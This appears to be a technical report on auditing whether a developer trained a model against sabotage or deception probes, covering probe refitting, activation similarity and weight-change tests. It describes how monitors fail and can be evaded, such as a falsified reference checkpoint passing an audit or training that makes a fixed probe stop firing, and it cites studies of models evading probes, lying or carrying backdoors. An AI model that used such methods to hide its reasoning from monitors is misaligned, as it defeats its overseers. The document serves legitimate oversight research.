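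The test set consisted of 57 public checkpoints with their refusals removed and 37 benign ones: 26 ordinary fine-tunes, nine merges of several models and two instruction-tuned models. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the activation gap and 0.90 for E₁. At the best threshold, it correctly flagged 53 of the 57 checkpoints with refusals removed and wrongly flagged five of the 37 benign ones, including two merges.

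An auditor will often face a kind of model that was not used to set the threshold. Hurtado simulated this by leaving out each model family in turn, setting the threshold on the rest and testing on that family. The comparison includes an earlier activation scan by Glen Messenger, which can run with or without a reference.

| Test on held-out families | Uses a reference? | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
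|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger's scan, absolute version | No | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Messenger's scan, reference version | Yes | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Activation gap ρ | Yes | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Weight share E₁ | Yes | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Both signals combined | Yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Hurtado credits the reference for the rise in detection from 0.35 to 0.42 and then to 0.83. The table supports only part of that. Adding a reference to Messenger's scan raised detection from 0.35 to 0.42 but more than tripled the false alarms, so it did not make the scan better overall. The larger rise, to 0.83, is between two tests that both use a reference but measure different things. A reference seems to help when the measurement uses it well. E₁ can't be computed without one, because there would be nothing to subtract.

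The false alarm rate of 0.11 comes from four of 37 models, and Hurtado gives a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.22. The rate would probably be higher on a more demanding set of innocent models, because the benign set included no safety-hardened models, which have extra training to refuse. When Hurtado applied such training to a model without refusals, the model went back to refusing every harmful request in the test, and E₁ was 1.0, the same as for a typical removal. An auditor checking a promise about probes should expect a similar problem. The most important innocent models to include are those whose training resembles a violation, such as models trained hard for honesty without a probe, because any test will look good on a benign set that lacks them.

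Of the two signals, the activation gap is easier to adapt. The auditor could replace the refusal direction with the direction a deception probe reads, and measure how much of the separation between honest and deceptive texts remains relative to the reference. E₁ is less promising. Removing refusals dominates the weight change because it is often the only thing someone does to a finished model, whereas a penalty on a probe's score during months of reinforcement learning would be one influence among many.

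### When the reference is false

Both of Hurtado's signals measure distance from the reference, so the audit is invalid if the reference is false. In the extreme case, someone submits the modified model as its own reference, so ΔW is zero, ρ is exactly 1, and the model looks unmodified. Hurtado also declared a different model that had already lost its refusals as the reference for two modified checkpoints. Both passed, with ρ at 0.69 and 0.73. This required no training, whereas the audit's other serious failure involved a model that its owner had trained to pass.

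Honest mistakes in choosing the comparison model do less damage. When Hurtado compared a modified Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained base model instead of its true parent, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the change.

For Model A, the developer might supply a "before" checkpoint that it saved after it had started penalising the model for setting off D3. D3 might then do equally badly on both models, and the auditor would see no drop. A matched control would hide the violation in the same way if it had been trained with the penalty without the auditor knowing. Either could happen without bad faith, since a developer with poor records could hand over the wrong file.

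Tests of ancestry offer some protection. Model-sharing sites let uploaders declare a model's parent, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the declaration is optional and nobody verifies it. The paper infers parentage from the way fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training texts, an increase that its descendants partly inherit. Given the actual fine-tuning examples, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time in family trees of seven to nine models, where guessing would succeed about 12 to 17% of the time. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic and colleagues, 2025) tests a single suspected parent by checking whether its outputs agree with the model's more often than those of unrelated control models do.

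These methods could show that a reference comes from the wrong family. They are much less useful against a contaminated checkpoint from the right family, because that checkpoint is an ancestor of the suspect model. Ogawa and colleagues also assume that the set includes every intermediate model, but this auditor should worry that one is missing.

Hurtado's remedy is to accept a reference model only if its publisher has signed its hash or hardware has attested its lineage, rather than rely on the uploader's choice. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the weights changes it. A signature shows who vouched for that hash. If an anonymous uploader has modified a Llama model, the auditor can check the reference against a hash signed by Meta, which had no part in the modification.

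In an audit of Model A, though, the developer is also the publisher. Its signature proves that the file is the one it signed, but not how it trained the weights. The hash is still useful if the developer deposits it with an outside party as soon as it saves the checkpoint, because the developer then can't substitute a more convenient file after a dispute begins. Attested lineage goes further by tying the weights to the training run that produced them, which requires evidence from the training process.

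Until such evidence exists, the auditor can at least check the reference itself, which Hurtado suggests as an untested second layer of protection. For Model A, the auditor would compare the "before" checkpoint with an earlier one, and so on back to the base model, ideally one whose hash was public before anyone had a reason to cheat. If the developer used D3 earlier than it admitted, the drop in D3's accuracy should appear at an earlier step. Comparisons further back are likely to include more ordinary training, though, which makes it harder to tell what caused the drop.

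## Testing whether probes have lost accuracy

Once the auditor of Model A has the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and a matched control, the obvious test is whether the sabotage probe D3 still works and, if it doesn't, whether a new probe would.

1. Collect texts labelled as sabotage or innocent, and set some aside for testing.
2. Run D3, unchanged, on the activations of the earlier checkpoint, the control and Model A.
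3. For each of the three models, fit a new probe of the same type to its activations, with the same number of labelled texts, and score it on the texts set aside.

If D3 fails on Model A but the refitted probe works, the activations still contain the information, but D3 decodes it incorrectly. If the refitted probe also fails, either the information is gone or a probe of that type can no longer detect it.

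### Setting up the measurement

Model A may rarely sabotage anything, which leaves the auditor with too few real examples of sabotage. The auditor can instruct it to pursue a hidden side task, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their agents, but the result then applies to instructed sabotage.

The version of D3 the auditor runs also matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of two Olmo models, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). The directions were almost identical across three post-training stages, with similarities of at least 0.998. The base models' directions were clearly different, with similarities of 0.72 and 0.83. A version of D3 fitted to the base model might therefore have been failing before the disputed stage began. The auditor should ask for every version and start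 with the one fitted to the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning.

AUROC alone can miss a change in a probe's false alarm rate, because it ignores the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an ordinary public update. In 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. Re-setting the threshold on benign prompts restored the intended false alarm rate in the first nine comparisons. An auditor who used only the old threshold would think that some of these probes had broken, even though their AUROC had barely changed.

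### A worked example

These AUROCs are invented. Each model processes texts that it wrote itself.

| Probe | Checkpoint before reinforcement learning | Matched control | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3, unchanged | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Refitted probe | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The D3 scores come from the earlier example, in which ordinary training explained most of the drop. Refitting the probes brings the control's score back to within 0.02 of the earlier checkpoint's but leaves Model A's 0.13 below it. If refitted probes on several other controls all scored between 0.92 and 0.95, the developer would need to explain why Model A's score is lower.

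One possible explanation is that Model A writes differently. Perhaps its sabotage has become subtler, and any probe would find it harder to spot. The auditor can check this by swapping the texts. A language model can process a text whoever wrote it, so the earlier checkpoint can read Model A's texts and Model A can read the earlier checkpoint's. Here are the invented results for D3:

| Texts written by | Read by the earlier checkpoint | Read by Model A |
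|---|---|---|
| The earlier checkpoint | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Model A | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Changing the writer lowers D3's score by 0.02 and changing the reader lowers it by 0.23, so nearly all of the drop comes from how Model A represents a given text. The auditor then repeats the comparison with refitted probes. Suppose a probe fitted to the earlier checkpoint's activations on Model A's texts scores 0.94, while a probe fitted to Model A's activations on the same texts scores 0.83. The texts then still contain signs of sabotage, and a probe can detect them better from the earlier checkpoint's activations than from Model A's. If both probes had scored 0.83, the change in writing would have explained Model A's lower score.

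A model may process another model's writing a little differently from its own, so the auditor should also give the earlier checkpoint the control's texts. The effect may be small, since the probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained worked well even though, for almost all the models they probed, every transcript in the fitting data came from other models.

### When the text doesn't contain the answer

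The swap is easy to interpret when a careful reader could label the text, as with an agent that misreports what a tool returned. It is harder when the label depends on the model, as with the denials of a hidden goal that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. A reference model that never had the goal isn't lying when it processes such a denial, so a low score for the reference model is correct and isn't evidence against the suspect.

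Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison as a control for lie detection in *The Geometry of Lies*. They tested a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned to deny knowing the user's gender when it did know, and scored its answers along a direction meant to capture whether the model knows something. The AUROC was 0.861 with the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.629 with the original model's activations on the same transcripts, so most of the signal was in the fine-tuned model's state. For some other models, which were fine-tuned to answer falsely when a trigger appears, the original model's activations already separated lies from honest answers, so the text was enough to tell them apart.

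The 0.861 is less impressive than it looks, because when Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same answers, the best 2.5% reached 0.824 or more. The equivalent test on a Mistral model gave 0.440, worse than chance. An auditor should also score random directions, since a probe that keeps an AUROC of 0.8 after training may do no better than some of them.

Which tokens a probe reads can also matter. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied how ordinary post-training changed models' judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a text. For two models with checkpoints from each training stage, Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint into another to see which ones carried the change. From the middle layers onward, activations at tokens after the text, such as those of the question, carried it, and activations at the text's own tokens did not. Ordinary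 training could therefore disturb a probe that reads the model's answer without disturbing one that reads the text being judged, and an auditor who tests both is more likely to notice this.

### Reading the results

The table assumes that both probes work on the earlier checkpoint. "Fails" means a clear loss of accuracy.

| Result on Model A | Does it point to training against a probe? | Innocent explanation it leaves open |
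|---|---|---|
| D3 fails, refitted probe works | Weakly, and only if D3 does clearly better on the control | Ordinary training changed how the model represents sabotage |
| Both fail | More strongly, if a refitted probe works on the control | Some other part of the training weakened the information, or the control is a poor match |
| Neither fails | No, but it doesn't rule it out | The developer kept its promise |
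| Only the text changed | Hardly at all | Training on outputs changed what the model writes |

Innocent fine-tuning often produces a failed D3 with a working replacement. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning cut a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In a smaller set of cases, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

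A refitted probe loses accuracy less often, but this can also happen when no promise was broken. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of one refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. About half the loss remained after refitting, so the auditor can't treat a refitted probe's shortfall as suspicious without knowing how large it is on a control.

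*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that training models to evade a monitor changed both their texts and their activations, and that the activations differed even on identical text. A change confined to the text is therefore less reassuring than it would be if training against a probe affected only activations. By itself, though, a change in the text is weak evidence of such training, because almost any training causes one.

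### What happened in the toxicity study

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, October 2025) compares training on probes with similar training that uses no probes. The researchers had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, reply to toxic online comments. A text classifier labelled the replies as toxic or not, and the researchers fitted linear probes to predict those labels from the model's activations.

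They then trained the model in two ways. In preference training, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, a detector picked the least and most toxic replies, and they trained the model to favour the least toxic one. The detector was the text classifier, one probe, or the average of ten probes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the toxic comments with no detector, with a penalty from one probe, or with a penalty from ten probes used in turn.

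After training, Wehner and Fritz measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of probes fitted beforehand to other data and never used in training, and of probes refitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
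| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no detector | 38% | 0.974* | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

*The same kind of probe, measured for comparison.

Before training, 22 or 23% of the replies were toxic. Preference training reduced this share whichever detector was used. Fine-tuning on toxic comments increased it, and the probe penalties prevented only a small part of the increase.

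The fine-tuning runs come closest here to comparing a suspect model with a matched control. Penalising one probe left it 0.032 below its counterpart in the run without a detector. The held-out probes were 0.010 lower, and the refitted ones were 0.015 higher. The old probe therefore got slightly worse and refitting repaired it, as in the first row of the auditor's table, but an auditor would probably miss such small differences. Wehner and Fritz suspect that the penalty lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies, which would leave their order mostly intact.

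After preference training, refitted probes scored 0.770 on the model trained with the text classifier and no probe, against 0.926 and 0.992 on the models trained with probes. An auditor who treated lost accuracy as a sign of training against probes would have flagged the wrong model.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probes read. A simpler possible explanation is that training didn't reward the model for altering its activations, because the probes only ranked replies that the original model had already written and never scored the model as it changed. A developer who did this would have used a probe to choose training data, which breaks Model A's promise but was likely to leave only a faint trace.

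That doesn't explain why the text classifier did so much damage. One possible reason is that the same classifier also supplied the labels for the probes. A model trained to score well on it may have learned to write replies that it misclassifies, which would make the labels used to score the probes less accurate. The researchers also collected activations while each model generated its own replies, so the toxic replies left after training may have been milder and harder to classify. Running every model on the same texts would have helped to settle this. The researchers ran each version only once and warn that the results are noisy, so the exact size of the reversal deserves little weight.

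### Do refitted probes recover?

The main later test used larger models and trained them directly on probe scores. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports on Mistral 7B, a Llama 3 8B model with its refusals removed, and Qwen3-14B. When the probe stayed fixed during training, it stopped flagging harmful replies that the models still produced. New probes fitted to the finished models worked as well as ever:

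| Harmfulness detector used in training | Refitted probe, Mistral 7B | Refitted probe, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, fixed | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, updated during training | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes, fixed | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes, updated during training | 0.85 | 0.87 |

For dishonesty in Qwen3-14B, refitted probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 after training with updated probes, against 0.99 before. On other sets of texts, including some not used in training, the scores mostly stayed within 0.04 of the original model's. The researchers take this as evidence that a developer can train against probes and still monitor the model. But it is a problem for a forensic test, because if a refitted probe does as well on a model trained against probes as on the original, an auditor can't use its accuracy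 to tell the two apart.

The updated probes turned by as much as 90 degrees during training, but probes can also point in very different directions without any intervening training. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples from the same model, and the probes' average cosine similarity was only 0.25. An auditor therefore cannot infer training just from a difference in direction between the old and refitted probes.

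Recovery may also be easier for harmfulness and toxicity than for deception. Both can usually be recognised from the text, so a competent language model will probably keep representing them. In one example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the trained model answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe, and a refitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The probe had detected the topic rather than an intention to help with a weapon. The dishonesty probes were trained on lies told under instruction. Neither this study nor the toxicity study tested probes on denials of a hidden goal, which can't be recognised as lies from the text. The training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and a developer's reinforcement learning could apply far more pressure.

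At least one use of probes in training destroys the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes an objective that pulled a model's activations towards what a probe could reconstruct from them. This removed whatever the probe couldn't recover, and freshly fitted probes lost accuracy too. The objective didn't reward the model for setting off a detector less often, so an auditor couldn't infer from even a clear failure of both probes that the developer had tried to hide anything.

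### Whether lost accuracy points the right way

Whether probes have lost accuracy is a poor sign of whether a model was trained against them. In the toxicity study, the largest loss was in a model trained without probes, while the later work found almost none in models trained directly against them. Ordinary training can also make refitted probes more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) shows that probes for whether a statement is true made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, at both 7 and 32 billion weights and for every number of labelled examples tested.

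The right baseline is therefore a matched control, not the earlier checkpoint. Suppose ordinary training would have raised a refitted probe's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95, but a penalty on D3's score held it at 0.90. Model A would match the earlier checkpoint, and only a comparison with the matched control, at 0.95, would reveal the 0.05 shortfall.

A fall in D3's raw scores might be a better sign of training against probes than a fall in its AUROC. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the fixed probe failed because its scores dropped on harmful and harmless replies together, while the two groups remained separable. Ordinary updates seem to raise scores more often than they lower them. Shire and Kim saw the false alarm rate at least double or halve in eleven comparisons, and it rose in ten of them. Those probes were for detecting harmful prompts, not sabotage,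 and one innocent update did lower the rate, so an auditor shouldn't rely heavily on this sign until someone has tested it on models with known histories. But checking for it takes almost no effort. If a threshold that flags 1% of innocent texts on the earlier checkpoint flags 3% on the control and none of 10,000 on Model A, the auditor should investigate what lowered the scores, even if D3's AUROC has hardly changed.

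## Looking for unusual patterns in activations and weights

Running D3 or a refitted probe requires labelled texts and examines only the parts of the activations that the probe uses. An auditor can also measure the overall shape of Model A's activations and weights and compare it with the earlier checkpoint and the matched controls. This requires no labels and might reveal the effect of a probe that the developer never disclosed. But almost everything else in training also affects these measurements.

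### Four measurements on activations

The auditor runs the same ordinary texts through each model and records the activation vector at one layer and one token, such as the last token of each text. This gives a matrix X for each model, with one row per text and one column per entry of the vector.

The simplest measurement counts dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. If the variances along these directions are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the count is the smallest k for which

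(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) ≥ 0.9

Suppose ten controls need between 52 and 60 principal components to explain 90% of the variance in their activations, and Model A needs only 31. This suggests that something has confined Model A's activations to fewer directions. In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to evade probes squeezed its activations into fewer dimensions, and they proposed looking for this sign. Narrower texts also lower the count, so every model must be run on the same texts. The count also ignores the last 10% of the variance, which may well contain the direction that a probe reads.

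Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, measures how similar two models' activations are. The auditor subtracts each column's average from the two matrices X and Y and computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and is high when texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Rotating all of a model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged.

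The auditor needs plenty of texts. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when the vectors have many more entries than there are texts. A debiased version fixes this.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a single activation vector h lies from a reference model's normal activations:

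distance(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The vector μ is the average of the reference activations, and the matrix Σ describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. A shift of 2 therefore counts much less along a direction in which activations normally vary by 5 than along one in which they normally vary by 0.1. The auditor sets a threshold that 1% of fresh reference activations exceed, then checks how many of Model A's activations exceed it. This method needs even more texts than CKA, because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer texts than vector entries.

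Finally, the auditor can look at which layers the change is concentrated in. At each layer, the auditor averages the difference between the two models' activations and divides the length of that average by the typical length of the reference's activations. If D3 reads layer 20 and Model A has a sharp peak there that no control shares, the auditor should find out why. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so a change that begins at layer 10 will usually still be present at layer 20. The layer where this ratio starts to rise therefore matters more than the layers where it is high. A rise in the upper layers is ordinary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites earlier work which found that fine-tuning mostly affects those layers.

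### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activation vectors have only two entries and the auditor has four texts. The first entry reflects the subject (2 for programming, −2 for finance) and the second reflects sabotage (1 if present, −1 if not). The reference model's activations are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the old probe reads the second entry.

The squared first entries add up to 16 and the squared second entries to 4, so the first direction holds 80% of the variance and the count is 2. The distance formula becomes √(h₁²/4 + h₂²), which gives every reference vector a distance of √2, or about 1.4.

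Now suppose Model A's second entry is always zero, so its activations no longer contain any information about sabotage. YᵀX has a single non-zero entry, 16, so the numerator of the CKA formula is 16² = 256. The denominator is the product of ‖XᵀX‖ = √(16² + 4²) ≈ 16.5 and ‖YᵀY‖ = 16. CKA is 256/(16.5 × 16), or about 0.97.

The table adds two other ways in which Model A could differ.

| Model A's activations | Components for 90% | CKA with reference | Largest distance | Old probe |
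|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | Works |
| Second entry always zero | 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | Fails |
| Every vector rotated by 90 degrees | 2 | 1 | 2.1 | Fails, but a refitted probe works |
| One sabotage text moved from (2, 1) to (2, 21) | 1 | 0.42 | 21.0 | Works |

When the sabotage information disappears, CKA hardly falls and the activations move closer to the reference's average, so a test that flags only large distances would pass the model. All three measurements look abnormal when the activations for one text move a long way, even though the probe works perfectly.

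### Similarity can change without function, and function without similarity

Both failures occur in real networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi et al., 2022) proved that moving a subset of the activations far enough in one direction can push CKA down to a low limit, even if nothing else changes. The subset can be a single text's activations, so one sufficiently extreme outlier among 10,000 texts can bring CKA close to zero.

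Davari and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. Shifting some of its activations without crossing the boundaries between classes brought the CKA between the original and shifted activations close to zero, yet a single linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy. They then retrained the network to change its CKA values while preserving its answers. They could make all its layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5% or 85.4%. They also made a chart of CKA values form the shape of a Christmas tree. They advise particular caution when nobody knows or controls the procedure that produced a model, which is the situation an auditor faces.

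Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested for the opposite failure in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, one by one, starting with the smallest. CKA showed a larger difference than it shows between two models trained from different random starting points only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

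CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, according to *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), so a few large components dominate the result. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that removing only the largest component cut CKA from 1 to 0.27 in synthetic data. A probe can read a direction of any size, but an auditor will learn very little about the small ones from CKA.

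Ding and colleagues prefer the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one model's activations as close as possible to the other's and measures the remaining difference. It detected the damage after about 85% of the components had been removed, when the probe was at 70%. A third measure, based on correlations, was more sensitive and detected it at 75%, but it also showed chance variation as a major difference. It gave a larger distance between the same layer of two models with different random starts than between any two layers of one model. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, and an auditor should not rely on CKA alone.

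### How much reruns of the same training differ

These numbers are hard to interpret until the auditor knows how much honest reruns differ. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. For each model they compared, they listed the 10,000 pairs of internal features most strongly active together. They defined the distance between two models as the share of all listed pairs that appeared on only one model's list.

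| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model | Runs further from the base than any two reruns from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Preference training, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning stands out clearly, but 300 steps of reinforcement learning don't, even though the model got better at its task. This suggests that an auditor would struggle to find one component of a reinforcement learning reward, although a developer would train for much longer.

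Chen and colleagues also found that one apparent mark of reinforcement learning, a strong concentration of connections on a few features, was already in the base model. Rebuilding the same list of pairs on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as a new training run did, so an auditor should process every model on the same hardware.

A small number of reruns also limits how certain the result can be. If a penalty on D3 had no effect, Model A would be one more run of the same recipe, and any of the k + 1 runs could have been the most unusual. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for distances between runs, showing that k reruns can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the difference. With four reruns, the lowest possible p-value is 0.2. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, which is not feasible for a frontier model.

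### What the weight change shows

The auditor can also subtract the earlier checkpoint's weights from Model A's, matrix by matrix, and compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of each difference ΔW. Hurtado summarised them by the share of the change in the strongest direction, and used this to detect removed refusals. Alternatively, the auditor can count the directions needed to reach 90% of the total squared singular values, or compute the stable rank, which is that total divided by σ₁². A low count or stable rank means that a few directions dominate the change.

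Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, tested whether these numbers can be used to tell what a model was trained on. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of data, using the same optimiser settings and number of tokens for all the text datasets. As a control for preference training, Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, so that there was nothing to learn overall. Both measures appear here as a fraction of the highest possible value.

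| Weight change from | Directions for 90% | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 0.541 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.531 | 0.093 |
| Python code | 0.543 | 0.094 |
| Real preferences | 0.536 | 0.053 |
| Preferences, half of them swapped | 0.537 | 0.055 |
| Wikipedia with the words scrambled | 0.440 | 0.042 |
| Random noise | 0.716 | 0.436 |

Every kind of training produced a more concentrated change than noise did, and the gap was much wider when measured by stable rank. But the change in the model that learned real preferences was almost indistinguishable from the change in the one that learned none. Training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated change, and Altaf doesn't know why. An auditor who took concentration as a sign of narrowly targeted training would therefore have wrongly suspected the developer who trained on scrambled text.

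Altaf also found that the published base model of OLMo 2 1B was unrelated to the fine-tuned model released with it. The cosine similarity between their weights was 0.00, compared with at least 0.99 for ordinary fine-tuned models. Stable rank alone would not have revealed the mismatch, because it was 0.077 for the difference between the unrelated models and 0.080 for the difference between the fine-tuned model and its true parent. The auditor should therefore check the cosine similarity first.

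Rounding can also mislead auditors, because developers usually store released weights at reduced precision. In OLMo 2's reinforcement learning stage, 52% of the stored weights did not change at all, and only 3% of the directions in the overall weight change were stronger than rounding alone could produce. An auditor should ask for the weights at the precision used in training.

Comparing the singular values of the two models' full weight matrices, without first subtracting one model's weights from the other's, is also a mistake. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that these values barely change in the attention layers after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, because training mostly rotates the singular vectors. Altaf added random noise to Qwen3-0.6B that was as large as the model's real post-training change. A common summary of the singular values changed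 by about 0.5%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%.

Weight changes can sometimes reveal the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in a fine-tuned matrix with every singular vector of the original. It calls a vector an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original vector is below a chosen threshold. LoRA usually produced intruders, except at very high ranks, while full fine-tuning produced almost none.

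Reinforcement learning also changes weights differently from supervised fine-tuning. Earlier studies cited in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that it changes fewer weights and disturbs their main directions less. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), three variants of supervised fine-tuning changed the weights in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.97. Reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh answers changed the weights in a direction almost perpendicular to those changes, though that result comes from a single run. An auditor might therefore catch a developer who misdescribed the training method, but that doesn't settle the question about D3, since a developer can add a probe's score to any of these methods.

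### Traces that can be read

Some tests also try to recover what the training was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an AI agent identified the aim of 30 of 33 fine-tuned models using two readouts of the activation difference on unrelated web text. One readout translated the difference into the words it most resembled. The other added the difference to the model's activations while the model answered everyday questions, which exaggerated whatever it had learned. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its readout still included "cat" and "kitty". Agents without these readouts identified only 39% of the aims, even though they could ask 50 questions instead of five.

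The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. The fine-tuning texts all share a theme, so a model predicts them better if it always represents that theme. When the researchers removed the trace, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the trace considerably. A penalty on D3's score has no such theme, so a readout would be more likely to show the developer's training tasks than to show the probe.

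*Watch the Weights* starts from the change in weights instead. It takes the 20 strongest directions of the change in each of two matrices per layer, records the range of each direction's cosine similarity with the activations on ordinary chats, and flags any text that falls outside a range. This resembles the Mahalanobis test. The nth ordinary text has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along any one direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take about 256,000 ordinary texts.

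On models with planted backdoors, the method flagged 93 to 100% of the answers in which the trigger was present, with under 1% false alarms. Its results were less consistent on three models trained to forget a topic, where it flagged between 36% and 95% of the relevant questions. In public chat models, it found undocumented specialities such as writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These are all things a model does in response to particular texts, and a model that merely sets off a probe less often may have no such behaviour to find.

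The most ambitious attempt uses no texts. *Weight Oracles* describes a language model with 3 billion weights that reads another network's weights directly and answers questions about it, such as whether it has dead neurons. The researchers trained the model on about 4,400 tiny networks, many with deliberate but harmless flaws and none with backdoors. They tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. For the standard kind of backdoor, the AUROC was 0.93, but at a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoors, the model also flagged 20% of the clean networks. Across four kinds of backdoor, including some designed to be hard to find, the AUROC was 0.81. A hand-made statistic did slightly better than the model on the kind it was designed for (0.927 against 0.889), but much worse on the faintest kind (0.445 against 0.774).

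This method would suit an auditor who has no reference model or examples of violations. But the networks had only about 2,000 weights each, and the researchers expect the method to need too much computation beyond a few million weights. Nobody has tried it on a network trained against a probe.

### Whether an anomaly points to a probe

Most of these tests can show that something changed Model A in an unusual way, but not that a probe was the target. They don't use D3, so a penalty on D3's score and an unusual batch of training data can produce the same result. An auditor who runs many of these tests will also find anomalies by chance. Four measurements at each of 40 layers give 160 results, and if each has a 5% false alarm rate, about eight will look suspicious even in a model that was never trained against a probe. The auditor should choose the measurements, layers and texts before seeing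 any results.

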